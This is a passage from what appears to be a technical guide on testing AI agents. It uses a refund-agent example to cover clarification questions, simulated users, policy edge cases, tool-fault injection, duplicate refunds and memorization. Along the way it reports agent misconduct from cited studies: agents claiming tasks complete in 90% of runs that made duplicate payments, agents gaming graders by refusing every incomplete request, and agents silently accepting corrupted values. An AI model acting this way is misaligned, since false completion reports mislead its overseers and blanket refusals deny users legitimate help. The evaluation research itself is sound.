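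The researchers also read 30 records in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had succeeded on the original task and failed on a variant. In 27, the agent never said that a value or conclusion might be wrong. In two it briefly expressed doubt, and in one it identified a problem but gave up without asking the user. The most common mistake, made in 13 runs, was accepting a corrupted value and using it in later steps.

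One of the published failures, from APEX-Agents, illustrates this lack of doubt. The agent had to calculate how much value a company would gain by buying another. The formula is

(X − Y) × Z,

where X is the buyer's value as a multiple of its annual earnings, Y is the multiple it pays for the other company, and Z is that company's annual earnings. With X = 17.1, Y = 4.5 and Z = $466 million, the gain is $5,871.6 million. The variant removed X from a plan in the earlier conversation, although the number still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open. The request also told the agent to hold the buyer's multiples constant, which was a clue that it needed them. The agent dismissed this instruction as irrelevant and reported 4.5 × 466 = $2,097 million, which is the purchase price.

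The audit doesn't show how often agents notice a problem in general, because it includes only failures and leaves out any run in which the agent became suspicious and recovered. It may also be missing some of this model's failures. Only ten of the 30 records come from APEX-Agents, where a fall of 41 points over 300 runs is equivalent to losing about 123 full successes. Partial credit could explain some of this difference, but probably not all.

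### Why the losses show brittleness

Each variant was run only once, so a failure may be due to the change or to the model's ordinary variation between runs. The 25 Toolathlon tasks are the ones, out of 79, whose original and twelve variants all finished within the researchers' computing budget. If some tasks didn't finish because the changes sent agents into long loops, the measured loss is too small. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the changes and was also one of the models tested. It had the second-smallest relative loss on APEX-Agents, which might reflect an advantage, but its loss on Toolathlon was close to the average.

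The single scaffold matters too, because agents ask questions more readily with some scaffolds than with others. *AM-Bench* paired five models with four scaffolds and gave them incomplete tasks. With the NullClaw scaffold, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs on average, compared with averages of 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three.

AgentPerturb's losses are evidence of brittleness, since small changes in the input made agents fail, but they do not by themselves show overfitting. A model that had never seen APEX-Agents could also go wrong when someone removes a necessary figure, and an incomplete or misleading task is harder for anyone. To show overfitting, a tester would also have to make the same changes to fresh cases and find a smaller loss there.

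### Grading questions and refusals

Before grading a missing-information variant, the tester must check that the missing fact matters. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) do this by running agents several times on each candidate variant without letting them ask questions. They call a gap outcome-critical if every run fails, divergent if some runs succeed and the results vary, and benign if the agents reliably work out the missing fact. They discard a candidate if removing the information leaves a different but complete task. For example, removing the ages from "find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves "find all users", which is a valid request, so an agent that lists all users has done nothing wrong. Of 233 candidates made from office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign, and 18 had become new tasks.

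In the refund variant with no order number, the customer writes: "I'd like a refund for my blender. It arrived 12 days ago and I haven't opened it." The simulated customer has her order number, 4821, but is instructed to give it only if the agent asks. Suppose the agent's search tool finds two $80 blenders delivered 12 days ago to different customers. An agent that picks one without asking will refund the right order half the time, so it would score 50% with a grader that checks only the end state. The grader therefore also has to check the log to confirm that the agent got the number before calling the refund tool.

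| What the agent does | End state | Asked for the number | Needless questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the order number and refunds order 4821 | Correct | Yes | 0 | Pass |
| Does the same, but also asks whether the box is unopened | Correct | Yes | 1 | Pass, with a lower question score |
| Picks the right order by luck | Correct | No | 0 | Fail |
| Picks the wrong order | Wrong | No | 0 | Fail |
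| Says it cannot find the order and ends the chat | No refund | No | 0 | Fail |

Trinh and colleagues use a score called Ask-F1 that gives credit for needed questions and penalizes needless ones. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concern something missing. Recall is the share of the missing facts that the agent obtains by asking. The score combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

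The agent that asked about the order number and the box has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.67. An agent that asks 50 questions, four of them relevant, and finds four of five missing facts scores 0.145. The formula counts every relevant question in the precision, even a repeated one, so an agent that asked for the order number five times would still score 1. The tester should therefore count repeats as needless.

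The tester also has to decide in advance which questions are reasonable. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, doesn't penalize an agent for requesting required identification or for reading back a code, dollar amount or other error-prone value to confirm it. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate phones, gives no credit for questions about facts that the agent could infer from the user's history. A vague question such as "Can you tell me more?" is better than none, but it doesn't identify what information is missing. The scoring guide in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) distinguishes agents that ask for all the withheld details from those that ask vague questions and those that go ahead without asking.

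An agent that always asks for the order number would pass this variant without noticing that the number is missing. The tester can detect this by also running the base case, where the customer has already given the number. *Ambig-SWE* includes such a control for coding agents, measuring both how often an agent fails to ask when the bug report is incomplete and how often it asks when the report is complete.

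Sometimes nobody can supply the missing fact. If the customer has lost her order number and the shop has no other way to verify the purchase, the agent should make no refund and explain what it needs. The grader should check that the agent asked for the number and gave the explanation, as well as that the database is unchanged. These variants need to be paired with ones in which the customer has the number. Otherwise an agent that refuses every incomplete request would get a perfect score, for the same reason that empty responses passed some airline tasks in *τ-bench*.

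A missing rule is harder to grade fairly than a missing fact. In one set of variants, *AM-Bench* removed restrictions, such as a ban on opening certain files, but still counted violations as failures. Agents completed 77.5% of these tasks, but no run both completed the task and respected the unstated rule. If nothing in the case suggests that permission might be necessary, breaking the rule doesn't show poor judgment. A tester who removes the 30-day limit from the refund policy should therefore leave a sign that a limit exists, such as the phrase "subject to the return period".

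### Errors by simulated users

These grading methods depend on a simulated user that reveals a fact only when the agent asks for it. If the simulated customer volunteers her order number in her second message, the agent can pass without asking for it. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 *τ-bench* tasks and found that the simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less when a conversation went wrong.

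Simulated users also make up information. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests computer-using agents with simulated users of varied personalities, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details not in the task, and 9% contradicted the task. Agents scored 0.14 on average when an answer contradicted the task and 0.29 otherwise. A tester who looked only at the scores could blame the agent for following a false answer.

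A stricter design reduces such errors. In *HiL-Bench*, a model only decides whether a question matches one of the registered gaps. If it matches, the software returns a stored answer; otherwise, the software returns "irrelevant question". The simulated user in *Ambig-SWE* is supposed to reply "I don't have that information" to anything the full bug report does not cover. Fixed answers make runs easier to compare, but they make the exchange less like a conversation with a real customer, who might misread the question or give last month's order number.

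In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on the 115 retail tasks of *τ-bench* and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing the simulated customer between the base cases and the variants could therefore create or hide a drop of nearly nine percentage points.

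The researchers then had people play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how many of five simulated runs had succeeded. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the hardest tasks, where all five simulated runs had failed, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where three of the five had succeeded. Chance may explain part of the unexpected success on the hardest tasks, because a task with a true success rate of 30% has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row. Among the American participants, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Testing only with a simulated customer who writes standard English would not reveal that difference.

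Testers can also evaluate the simulated user separately. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores how well the simulated user follows its instructions, independently of the agent's success. For the refund variant, a program can search each conversation for "4821" and flag every run in which the customer gave the number before the agent asked. Testers should rerun those conversations whether or not the agent succeeded.

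### How often agents ask, and what asking gains

Agents differ widely in how often they ask the user questions. Pu and colleagues tested five models on 285 incomplete variants from three benchmarks, with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user. A variant counted as solved if at least one of three runs succeeded. The table gives examples from MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro.

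| Benchmark | Model | Runs in which it asked | Solved without a user | Solved with a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |

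Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in 11% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro but 73% on MCP-Atlas, so a model's tendency to ask isn't fixed. Not asking was sometimes justified on SWE-Bench Pro, because agents could work out the missing fact in 35 of the 100 variants. GPT-5.2 gained 22 points from asking on the SWE-Bench Pro variants, but across the benchmarks, a grading model judged that it had asked too much in 38% of the runs where it asked questions.

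Pu and colleagues kept only MCP-Atlas tasks that both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could solve, so both models scored 100% on the complete tasks. The fall from 100% to 47% or 42% is partly due to this selection. The comparison with and without a user avoids this problem because both conditions use the same variants.

The wording of the agent's instructions also affects how often it asks. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting beside it waiting for questions, it asked 266 questions, and asking raised its average partial score by 25.6 points. When they told it that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions, and the gain was 16.7 points. The prompt in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) includes a warning that the task may lack critical information and an instruction to ask for missing details. Asking rates under such a prompt measure whether an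 agent can find a gap after a warning, not whether it would notice one in ordinary use.

In *Ambig-SWE*, encouraging models to ask questions affected some more than others. When the instructions merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask on 44% of the incomplete bug reports and asked needlessly on 8% of the complete ones. When the instructions described asking as critical to success, those rates fell to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under either instruction. Under the stronger instruction, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions on 94% of the incomplete reports and 93% of the complete ones, so whether it asked depended little on whether anything was missing.

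In a separate experiment, *Ambig-SWE* required the agents to ask questions. This raised their success rate on incomplete reports by up to 74% in relative terms, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on complete reports. These figures show what agents can gain by asking, but most would not have asked without the requirement. The models tested are also more than a year old.

Newer models still rarely asked questions in *PersonaCUABench*. On tasks that involved finding information, where users often left requirements out, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked across the whole benchmark, only 24% were about an omitted requirement, and 53% were about something the user had already stated. On the information tasks, even when agents asked about the omitted requirement, they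 met it in only 10 of 33 cases (30%), compared with 61% when the original request had stated it.

Agents do much worse when they have to discover several gaps as they work. Trinh and colleagues removed or obscured three to five facts in each of 300 coding and database tasks, and agents had to resolve every gap to pass. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% with complete information and 39.3% when it had to ask, counting the best of three runs. On the coding tasks, its success fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. The decline is steeper because agents must resolve every gap. The model found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it found each gap independently with that probability, it would find every gap in a task with four gaps in about 14% of single runs (0.61⁴).

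*AM-Bench* estimates how much asking questions would help, without simulating a user. Agents received no reply to their questions, so part of the fall in completion described earlier for tasks with unclear or missing goals came from runs in which an agent sensibly stopped to ask. When an agent asked a question, the researchers replaced that run's result with the same agent's average result on the complete task. This raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2% when a restriction was missing, mainly because agents rarely asked about restrictions. The method assumes that the user would supply everything missing, including facts the agent did not ask for, so the real gains would probably be smaller.

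*Beyond Correctness* (2026) required agents to ask a set number of questions before writing a database query. More questions improved the results, but each additional one helped less. With ten questions, an average of 4.8 matched a known ambiguity, 2.9 concerned unimportant details and 1.8 were ones the user could not answer. Training may work better than requiring more questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with rewards for relevant questions and penalties for irrelevant ones. The model got better at asking questions and at solving held-out tasks. A version trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on coding tasks, which suggests that the improvement did not depend on patterns in the training cases.

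## Edge cases and tool faults

A complete and accurate request can still be hard to handle if it falls at the edge of a rule or if a tool fails. Fixed test sets tend to have few such cases. Suppose the deliveries in the refund team's forty cases are all either less than three weeks or more than six weeks old, and no payment fails in any case. An agent that uses a limit of "about a month" would pass every case, and so would an agent that repeats every failed payment.

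### Finding the edges of a policy

*AdaT²* (Muñoz, 2026) describes each condition in a policy as a boundary between requests that the agent must treat differently. A tester can find these boundaries by listing each rule with the quantity it depends on. The tester then writes a case on each side of every boundary, as close to it as possible.

| Rule or quantity | One side | The other side |
|---|---|---|
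| 30-day limit | Delivered 30 days ago: refund | Delivered 31 days ago: no refund |
| Item must be unopened | Box still sealed: refund | Seal broken, item never used: no refund |
| Amount left to refund | $40 of the $80 already paid back: refund up to $40 | All $80 already paid back: no refund |
| Number of orders in the request | One: one decision | Two: a separate decision for each |

As with other variants, everything else in these cases should stay ordinary.

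AdaT² automates part of this work. A language model plays the customer, and AdaT² extracts statements from the agent's replies and writes tests around them. In a trial with eight deliberate policy faults in an airline setting and eight in a retail setting, its tests detected all the airline faults and four of the retail ones. Tests from AgentEval, the method in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), detected five airline faults and two retail ones. AgentEval produced fewer than a third as many tests, so the comparison doesn't show that individual AdaT² tests are better.

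Language models miss some boundaries when they write tests unaided. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) examined tests that four models wrote for small pieces of code. The tests covered about 93% of the relevant true-or-false values, but only 39% of the empty values, 35% of the missing ones and 24% of the negative ones. A tester who asks a model for edge cases should therefore give it a list of boundaries, including an order with no items and a refund of $0.

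### Combining rules

An agent that applies two rules correctly one at a time can still make a mistake when both apply. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, includes a customer who is due credits of $8,669.18 and $6,272.91 for two returns, with processing fees already deducted. In 27 of 32 attempts, the four models tested credited these amounts and then charged the fees again. In 23 of those attempts, the customer ended up $344.20 short.

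Four conditions are worth combining for the refund agent: whether the order arrived 30 or 31 days ago, whether the returned goods are unopened or opened, whether the customer returns the whole $80 order or one of the two $40 items in it, and whether she asks about this order alone or also about a second one, an unopened $45 item that arrived 10 days ago. Testing every combination takes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 cases.

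Pairwise combination requires only that every pair of values from two different conditions appear together in at least one case. Four conditions form six pairs, each with four combinations of values, which makes 24 combinations to cover. Five cases are enough:

| Delivered | Condition | Goods returned | Orders in the request | Correct refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 days ago | Opened | Whole order | One | None |
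| 31 days ago | Unopened | One item | Two | $45 |
| 30 days ago | Opened | One item | Two | $45 |
| 30 days ago | Unopened | Whole order | Two | $80 and $45 |
| 30 days ago | Unopened | One item | One | $40 |

The saving grows quickly. With ten two-valued conditions, full combination needs 1,024 cases and pairwise combination needs six.

A pairwise set can fail to test a combination of conditions when a refusal makes some of them irrelevant. In the refund table, two rows combine a one-item return with a second order, but the first order gets no refund in either row. The agent never has to refund $40 on one order and $45 on another, so it would pass even if it confused the two amounts. The tester should add that combination as a sixth case and check every pairwise set she builds for rows with the same problem.

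A pairwise case changes several things at once, so the tester should check the single-boundary cases first. If the agent passes those but repeatedly fails the combination, the interaction is the likely cause.

### What counts as a correct recovery

Tools can also fail. Testers study this by fault injection, which means deliberately making a tool malfunction at a chosen point in the run.

| Fault | What happens in the refund case | Correct recovery | What the grader inspects |
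|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The order lookup returns nothing | Try again a few times, then tell the customer that the lookup isn't working | The end state, the number of attempts and the final message |
| Partial reply | The lookup reports two orders but lists only one | Request the rest before deciding | Whether the agent dealt with both orders |
| Stale data | The payment record runs two minutes behind and doesn't yet show a refund | Wait two minutes and read it again | The number of refunds and when the agent requested them |
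| Renamed field | "delivered_at" has become "delivery_date" | Read the new field | The date the agent used, and whether it came from the record |
| Success reported as failure | The refund tool sends the $80 but returns an error | Check the payment record and don't pay again | The number of refunds in the payment log |

The last fault needs a second check because an order marked "refunded" looks the same after one refund or two. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) therefore grade each run with both the benchmark's original grader and a program that also reads the log of tool calls. A run that refunds an order twice can pass the original grader but fail the second check.

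An agent whose payment request times out can't tell from the error alone whether the payment went through. The tester should write two cases with the same error message, one in which the $80 was sent and one in which it wasn't. An agent that always retries passes the second case but pays twice in the first, while an agent that never retries passes the first but leaves the second unpaid. Only an agent that checks whether the payment went through can be relied on to pass both. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) applies this idea to single decisions by scoring each one against every hidden outcome that fits the error message.

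Checking works well when the payment record is up to date. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models in 25,930 runs on simulated services such as billing, email and support tickets. The models had instructions to perform every action exactly once. When an action had succeeded but its confirmation was lost, frontier models repeated it in 0.5% of runs and weaker models in 18%.

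The same frontier models caused a duplicate in 56% of runs when the original request was still on its way and took effect later. Li proves that checking alone cannot prevent this. Suppose the agent sees a timeout, checks the record and finds no payment. It cannot tell whether the request was lost or is still on its way. If the request was lost, the agent has to send it again to complete the task. But an agent that does this will also resend a request that is only slow, and the customer will be paid twice. Waiting helps only if there is a known limit on how late a request can arrive.

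The remedy is an idempotency key, a label attached to a request so that the service carries it out at most once. When Li made keys available for every action, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. If the refund tool has no keys, a tester should not fail an agent for declining to retry in the slow-payment case, because the correct outcome there is to hand the request to a person.

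The agent still has to use the right key. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labeled an extra key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key".

A refund tool may also hide the mistake. In Li's billing service, repeating a refund has no further effect. On an $80 order, a payment system that caps refunds at the amount paid would block a second $80 refund but allow a second $40 refund, so the partial refund is the better case for this fault. The grader also can't rely on the agent's closing message, because agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs where Li found a duplicate.

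### ReliabilityBench and AgentCE-Bench

Gupta's ReliabilityBench (January 2026) combines faults with rewording and repeated runs. Its central measure, the reliability surface R(k, ε, λ), is the probability that all k runs succeed when the rewording has strength ε and the faults have intensity λ. At λ = 0.2, the software disturbs 17.5% of tool calls with timeouts, rate limits (refusals because of too many requests), partial replies, changed field names or stale data.

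Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each model ran with two scaffolds: ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion, which adds a step in which the model reviews its failures. With three strengths of rewording, two fault levels and two runs of each combination, each model made 480 runs. When the rewording strength rose from zero to ε = 0.2, success fell from 96.9% to 88.1% for Gemini and from 95.0% to 88.8% for GPT-4o. With rewording and faults together, Gupta reports 84.0% success for Gemini.

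The figures for faults are less dependable. Gupta reports that faults lowered ReAct's success rate by 7.5 percentage points and Reflexion's by 10.0. The paper's other results show exactly the same drops for rewording, so the paper may have repeated the numbers by mistake. The 96.9% baseline is also doubtful. It equals 155 successes in 160 runs, but only 80 of Gemini's runs with the original wording were free of faults, so the baseline apparently includes runs with faults.

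A separate experiment tested one kind of fault at a time, with 80 runs for each. Success was 98.8% with timeouts, 97.5% with partial replies, 96.3% with a mixture and 93.8% with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but they caused only two more failures than the mixture and four more than timeouts. The timeouts were also easy to handle because the software returned an error without running the tool, so an agent could retry without checking whether the first call had worked and never cause a duplicate.

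*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) points out that ReliabilityBench covers only two models and short tasks. Shorter tasks are less likely to encounter a fault. If each tool call fails 17.5% of the time, a run with five calls has a 38% chance of encountering none.

In *AgentCE-Bench*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested much longer tasks, in which an agent fills gaps in a timetable or similar plan without breaking limits on cost or workload. They rejected tool calls at random with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Performance fell noticeably at 0.1 and further at 0.3, especially on tasks with many gaps and many misleading options. The model averaged 156 steps per task in the main experiment, so if each step is one call, a rate of 0.1 means about 16 rejections per run. Testers should report the number of faults per run as well as the rate per call.

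This experiment tested only one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and only on course timetables. Yang and colleagues published the results as colored grids and gave no overall success rate for each level. The main benchmark has just one task for each combination of gaps and misleading options, so a single square in a grid is weak evidence. A rejected call also has no hidden effect, and the agent only needs to repeat it.

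### Newer models and silent errors

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on customer-service and search tasks, including *τ²-bench*, while disturbing either the customer's messages or the tools' replies. On average, the models lost 20.8% of their original success rate. Disturbing the tools' replies lowered success more than disturbing the customer's messages. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 81% of the *τ²-bench* tasks originally, 72% with disturbed messages and 61% with disturbed replies. Qwen3-Max, with its reasoning mode on, had the highest original score at 87% but fell to 56% with disturbed replies.

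Of the nine kinds of disturbance, a tool's failure to return a valid reply did the most damage. For most models, disturbances in the middle of a run did more harm than those at the start or end. A team testing a refund agent should therefore inject the same fault at several points, such as the order lookup and the payment.

ToolMaze separates faults that produce an error message from silent ones, in which the reply has the right form but the wrong content, such as a negative stock count. It also separates faults that disappear on a second attempt from permanent ones. If a fault is permanent and no other tool can do the job, the correct response is to stop and report it. The two distinctions together give four kinds of fault. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 400 tasks with no fault and with each of the four kinds, and repeated the tasks with faults using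 a prompt that warned that tools might fail or return unexpected data.

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | Not applicable | 71.3% | Not applicable |
| Error message, temporary | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| Error message, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Silent, temporary | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
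| Silent, permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

These losses are far larger than those in the Princeton study, whose software retried most failed calls before the agent saw an error. The warning almost eliminated Claude's loss from temporary errors, so much of that loss came from how the agent approached the task rather than an inability to recover. But the researchers gave the warning only on tasks with faults, so the results don't show whether it would make agents distrust correct replies.

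Silent errors also occur in real services. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research databases with slightly wrong requests. Eleven answered at least one of these requests without reporting an error, for example by ignoring a misnamed filter. One of those answers gave a count that was 691 times too large. In the refund case, a lookup that ignored the customer's name would return other people's orders.

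An agent can't detect a plausible wrong count by reading it, but extra queries can expose it. The counts of opened and unopened orders, for instance, must add up to the total, which is a metamorphic relation like those described earlier. Dip and colleagues had the scaffold run such checks for seven open models. When the database had a silent fault, 74.0% of answers were wrong without the checks, and 70.1% were wrong when the scaffold only warned the agent that a check had failed. Telling agents in advance that they could answer "cannot be determined" reduced the error rate to 18.2%, and withholding the suspect number reduced it to 1.7%.

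The last two figures fell mainly because agents declined to answer, not because they found the correct count. A grader that accepts only the correct count would miss this improvement. The refund team should likewise record wrong refunds separately from runs in which the agent makes no refund and explains that it can't verify the order.

### Weighting rare cases

A test set full of edge cases and faults measures where an agent is weak. To estimate its expected success in use, the S(range) of the first section, the tester combines the results for each kind of case:

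expected success = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where wᵢ is the share of real requests of kind i and sᵢ is the agent's success rate on them. Suppose the refund team tests 100 cases and takes the shares from the shop's records.

| Kind of case | Share of real requests | Test cases | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 40 | 96% |
| At a policy boundary | 3% | 30 | 60% |
| Tool fault | 2% | 30 | 40% |

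The plain average over the test set is 68%, while the expected success rate in use is 94%. Both figures are needed, because 68% alone would make the agent look far worse than most customers would find it, and 94% alone would hide that it mishandles most tool faults. In 10,000 requests, the agent would fail about 620 times, and 240 of those failures would come from the 5% of requests that involve a boundary or a fault. These failures may also cost the shop more than the others, since a duplicate refund loses it $80 while an unnecessary question costs it almost nothing.

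It makes sense to test rare cases more often than they occur. A random sample of 100 requests would contain about two tool faults, too few to estimate how well the agent handles them. With 30 tool faults, the standard error of the 40% figure is about nine percentage points, which adds less than 0.2 points to the uncertainty of the weighted estimate. The share of each kind of request can affect the estimate more. If tools failed in 10% of requests instead of 2%, with correspondingly fewer ordinary requests, expected success would fall to 89%.

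Published averages often weight tasks in proportions that match nobody's actual work. Yang and colleagues note that three models scored about 74–79% on the retail tasks of *τ²-bench* and 34–49% on its telecom tasks, so an average of the two is of little use to a shop.

Weighting corrects the mix of cases, but not for unusually hard cases within one kind. Wang and colleagues tuned the instructions for generating their disturbances to disrupt an agent built on o3 as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. The tester therefore can't use the resulting success rates as s in the formula, even if she knows exactly how often tools fail. She needs faults copied from the shop's own logs, in the proportions in which they occurred there. Results on deliberately difficult faults belong in the separate report on weaknesses.

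Lia and Dipta separate such results by running each task in a normal setting and again with added hazards, including misleading messages and failed actions. Across 16 models, average success was 69.5% in the normal setting and 31.3% with all the applicable hazards at once. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 96.6% to 56.0%. A buyer could use the scores with hazards to compare agents, but would need to know how often each hazard occurs at work to predict the agents' success there.

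## New and altered cases that separate memory from ability

An agent that has memorized the $80 refund can pass every paraphrase of the case, because a paraphrase keeps the customer's name, the order number and the blender, and the agent might recognize the case from any one of them. A tester who suspects memorization needs cases in which the agent can't recognize the original or the remembered answer is wrong.

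Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how much memorization a paraphrased test can miss. They changed the tasks of SWE-bench Verified in four ways and ran the same simple coding agent on each version. They reworded the bug report, replaced the project's own names for its files, classes and functions, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it does. Names were replaced consistently, so `QuerySet`, a well-known class in Django, could become `LedgerSuite` in both the bug report and the code. Software then translated the agent's commands back into the real names. After reordering or rewriting code, they ran the project's tests to confirm that the bug was still there and that everything else still worked.

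| Model | Original | Report reworded | Names replaced | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on 300 tasks | 56.7% | Not tested | Not tested | 42.3% |

Rewording the reports lowered success by at most two percentage points, while new names lowered it by six to seven, so a tester who only paraphrased the reports would have seen almost no drop. The 300 tasks for Gemini were those with the strongest signs of memorization in an earlier experiment. In that experiment, the models saw a task's identifier and a few details of the report but no code. Each model recalled something specific, such as the right file or the logic of the fix, for more than 65% of the tasks.

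Renaming could also lower scores simply by making the code harder for anyone to follow, since `LedgerSuite` is a less informative name for the class than `QuerySet`. To check this, Chen and colleagues applied all four changes to 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.3%) both with and without the changes. This supports memorization as the explanation, but only weakly, because so few tasks were solved. On SWE-bench Verified, the model solved 24% fewer tasks after the changes. The same drop from 19 would be only four or five tasks, which chance could have masked.

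The number of actions gives clearer evidence. The four changes made GPT-5.4-mini take 76% more actions on SWE-bench Verified but only 8% more on the new tasks. Most of the extra actions went into finding the right code. In one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 and still submitted the same fix. Memorization can save an agent work without changing its success rate, so a tester should record the number of actions as well as the result.

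For the refund agent, the equivalent variant changes the customer name, order number and product throughout the case but keeps the price and dates. The correct outcome is still an $80 refund to the original card.

### Altered facts and refilled templates

A changed-outcome variant, such as one with a lower price, is a more direct test because the agent's wrong answers can indicate why it failed. Suppose the agent succeeds in 95 of 100 runs on the base cases and in 70 of 100 after the tester lowers the prices. If the agent refunds the old amount in 24 of the 30 failed runs, it has probably memorized the cases. If the failures are a mix of refusals, crashes and refunds of other amounts, memorization is a less likely cause.

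This works only if an ordinary mistake would not produce the old answer. When the tester changes the price from $80 to $60 everywhere, the figure 80 no longer appears in the case. If the tester instead moves the delivery to 31 days ago, an $80 refund is weaker evidence of memorization, because an agent that never counts the days would also refund $80.

*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested models on simple, familiar reasoning problems in Chinese with one condition subtly changed. Performance losses could exceed 50%, and neither extra instructions nor worked examples fixed this. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. A changed condition in a famous problem can also look like a typing error, and a model that silently corrects it will give the old answer even if it can solve the new problem. This ambiguity doesn't arise when the change is to a price in an order record.

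A template extends the idea to many items, prices and delivery dates, so that a memorized answer is right only by coincidence.

The best-known example is *GSM-Symbolic*, in which Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. The researchers concluded that the models were reproducing patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

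That conclusion is open to two objections. First, the score on the originals comes from only 100 questions, so a score of 85% has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, and a gap of a few points may be due to chance. Second, many of the new numbers were larger, which makes the arithmetic harder. In the paper's main example, the original question has a total of 62 toys, but its template draws totals from 100 to 500. The strongest models were barely affected. GPT-4o scored 95% on the originals and 94.9% on the new versions.

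The refund team can avoid the second problem by drawing new prices and dates from the same range as the old ones. If every original order was a round amount under $100, an agent could fail on a $1,347.86 order because it handles larger or uneven amounts badly, not because it memorized the original cases.

### Fresh cases of the same difficulty

An altered case keeps the structure of its base case, which the agent may have learned. A new case written after the model's training data ends avoids this problem, but it may be harder or easier than the old cases, and a difference in difficulty looks the same as memorization in the average score.

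Researchers encountered this problem in image recognition before language models. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, so years of development against the same test set had apparently not given some models an undeserved advantage over others. Recht and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to slightly harder images.

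They had tried to prevent such a difference by matching old and new images on how often people agreed with their labels. But they estimated each agreement rate from a small number of people, so some new images seemed clearer than they were and entered the test set. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) corrected for this error and found that only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point fall in accuracy remained unexplained.

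Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for language models in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write GSM1k, a new set of problems in the style of GSM8K, and matched the two sets on human solve rate, number of solution steps and size of answers. Some families of models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Because some models did equally well on both sets, the new one can't have been much harder overall, which makes the other models' losses better evidence of overfitting. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text also tended to lose more.

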